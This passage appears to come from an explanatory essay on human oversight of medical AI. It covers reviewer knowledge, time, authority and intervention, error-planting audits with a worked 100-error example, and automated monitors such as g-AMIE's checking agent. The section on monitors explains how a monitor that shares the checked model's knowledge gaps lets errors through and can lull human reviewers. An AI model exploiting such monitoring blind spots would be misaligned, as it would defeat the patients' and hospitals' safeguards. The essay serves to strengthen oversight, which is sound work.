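| Time | Time available per case, compared with the time a careful check takes | Reviewers catch fewer errors when the queue is long |
| Authority | How often reviewers reject outputs, and what rejecting one involves | Accepting takes one click, but rejecting requires a written justification |
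| Ability to intervene | How long a correction takes to reach the people treating the patient | Treatment starts before the correction arrives |

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* suggests a minimum that clinicians should know about an image-reading tool: how well it performed in validation, how it is known to fail, and which populations supplied the training data. A short test with real cases would show whether clinicians can use this information. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that institutions should specify who reviews a decision, when, and with what power to reverse it. Written rules are easy to check, but a hospital should also find out what happened to the last few people who used their power to reverse a decision.

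Time may be the hardest condition to provide. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Price's argument that medical schools will gradually close gaps in clinicians' knowledge of AI, but rushed care will continue to limit oversight, especially where money is short.

Planting known errors in the review queue tests all four conditions together. The hospital mixes old cases with established answers, including some that the AI got wrong, into the new ones. Reviewers know that the queue includes old cases but not which ones they are. The software reveals the established answer after they decide, and no patient is at risk. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

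Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that error detection depends on whether an error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. This suggests following each planted error to the point where the process fails. Suppose a hospital plants 100:

- In 80, the screen shows enough information to reveal the error.
- Reviewers notice 50 of those.
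- They override the AI in 45.
- The correction would have arrived in time in 40.

Overall, 60% of the hospital's errors get through, the same value of *a* as in the residual-error model, but the hospital now knows where to act. Giving reviewers more authority could help them correct at most the 5 errors they noticed and let stand, while more time or better knowledge might help with the 30 they didn't notice. The manufacturer has to change the product to address the 20 that the screen didn't reveal.

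The old cases the AI got right are just as useful, because they show how often reviewers overturn correct outputs. Repeating the exercise each year would also show whether reviewers become less careful.

About 90 planted errors are enough to estimate a 60% acceptance rate to within 10 percentage points. A department that reads 500 films a day and plants an error in 1 of every 200 would need about seven weeks. A single radiologist reading 50 a day would need well over a year, so the method is better for judging a department than for ranking its staff. Planting errors could also make people more vigilant, so the results would not reflect ordinary practice, but a hospital that kept planting them indefinitely might welcome the effect.

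### Automated help for the reviewer

A 2026 commentary in Nature proposes using automated monitors to support human reviewers. A monitor could read every output and flag those most likely to be wrong for the reviewer, which would help where reviewers have too little time or errors are rare.

g-AMIE contains a monitor of this kind, although it supports the ban on advice and not the physician's review. Before each reply reaches the patient, a second AI agent checks it for individual advice and can revise it up to three times. Raters still found possible advice in 10% of consultations, though none that they considered definite.

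The main objection is that a monitor may share the faults of the AI it checks. In g-AMIE, both run on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. If that model hasn't learned that a medicine is dangerous in early pregnancy, it may recommend the medicine and then approve the recommendation. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, of which 60 are slips and 40 come from gaps in knowledge that the monitor shares. If the monitor catches 90% of the slips and 10% of the rest, it catches 58 errors, whereas a company that had tested it only on slips would expect it to catch 90.

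The 42 remaining errors may also become harder for a person to catch, because a reviewer can take the lack of an alert from the monitor as confirmation that the AI is right. A monitor built on a different model may share fewer of the AI's faults, but models trained on similar material can still make similar mistakes. Ordinary software that compares a prescription with the patient's allergy record would not share a language model's gaps in knowledge, but it can apply only the rules people have written and would miss any allergy that was never recorded.

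Hospitals can test a monitor the way they would test a reviewer, by planting errors. They should include errors the AI has actually made, and compare reviewers who have the monitor with reviewers who don't. Otherwise they could end up with a monitor that catches most of the errors people would have caught anyway, while people stop looking for the others.
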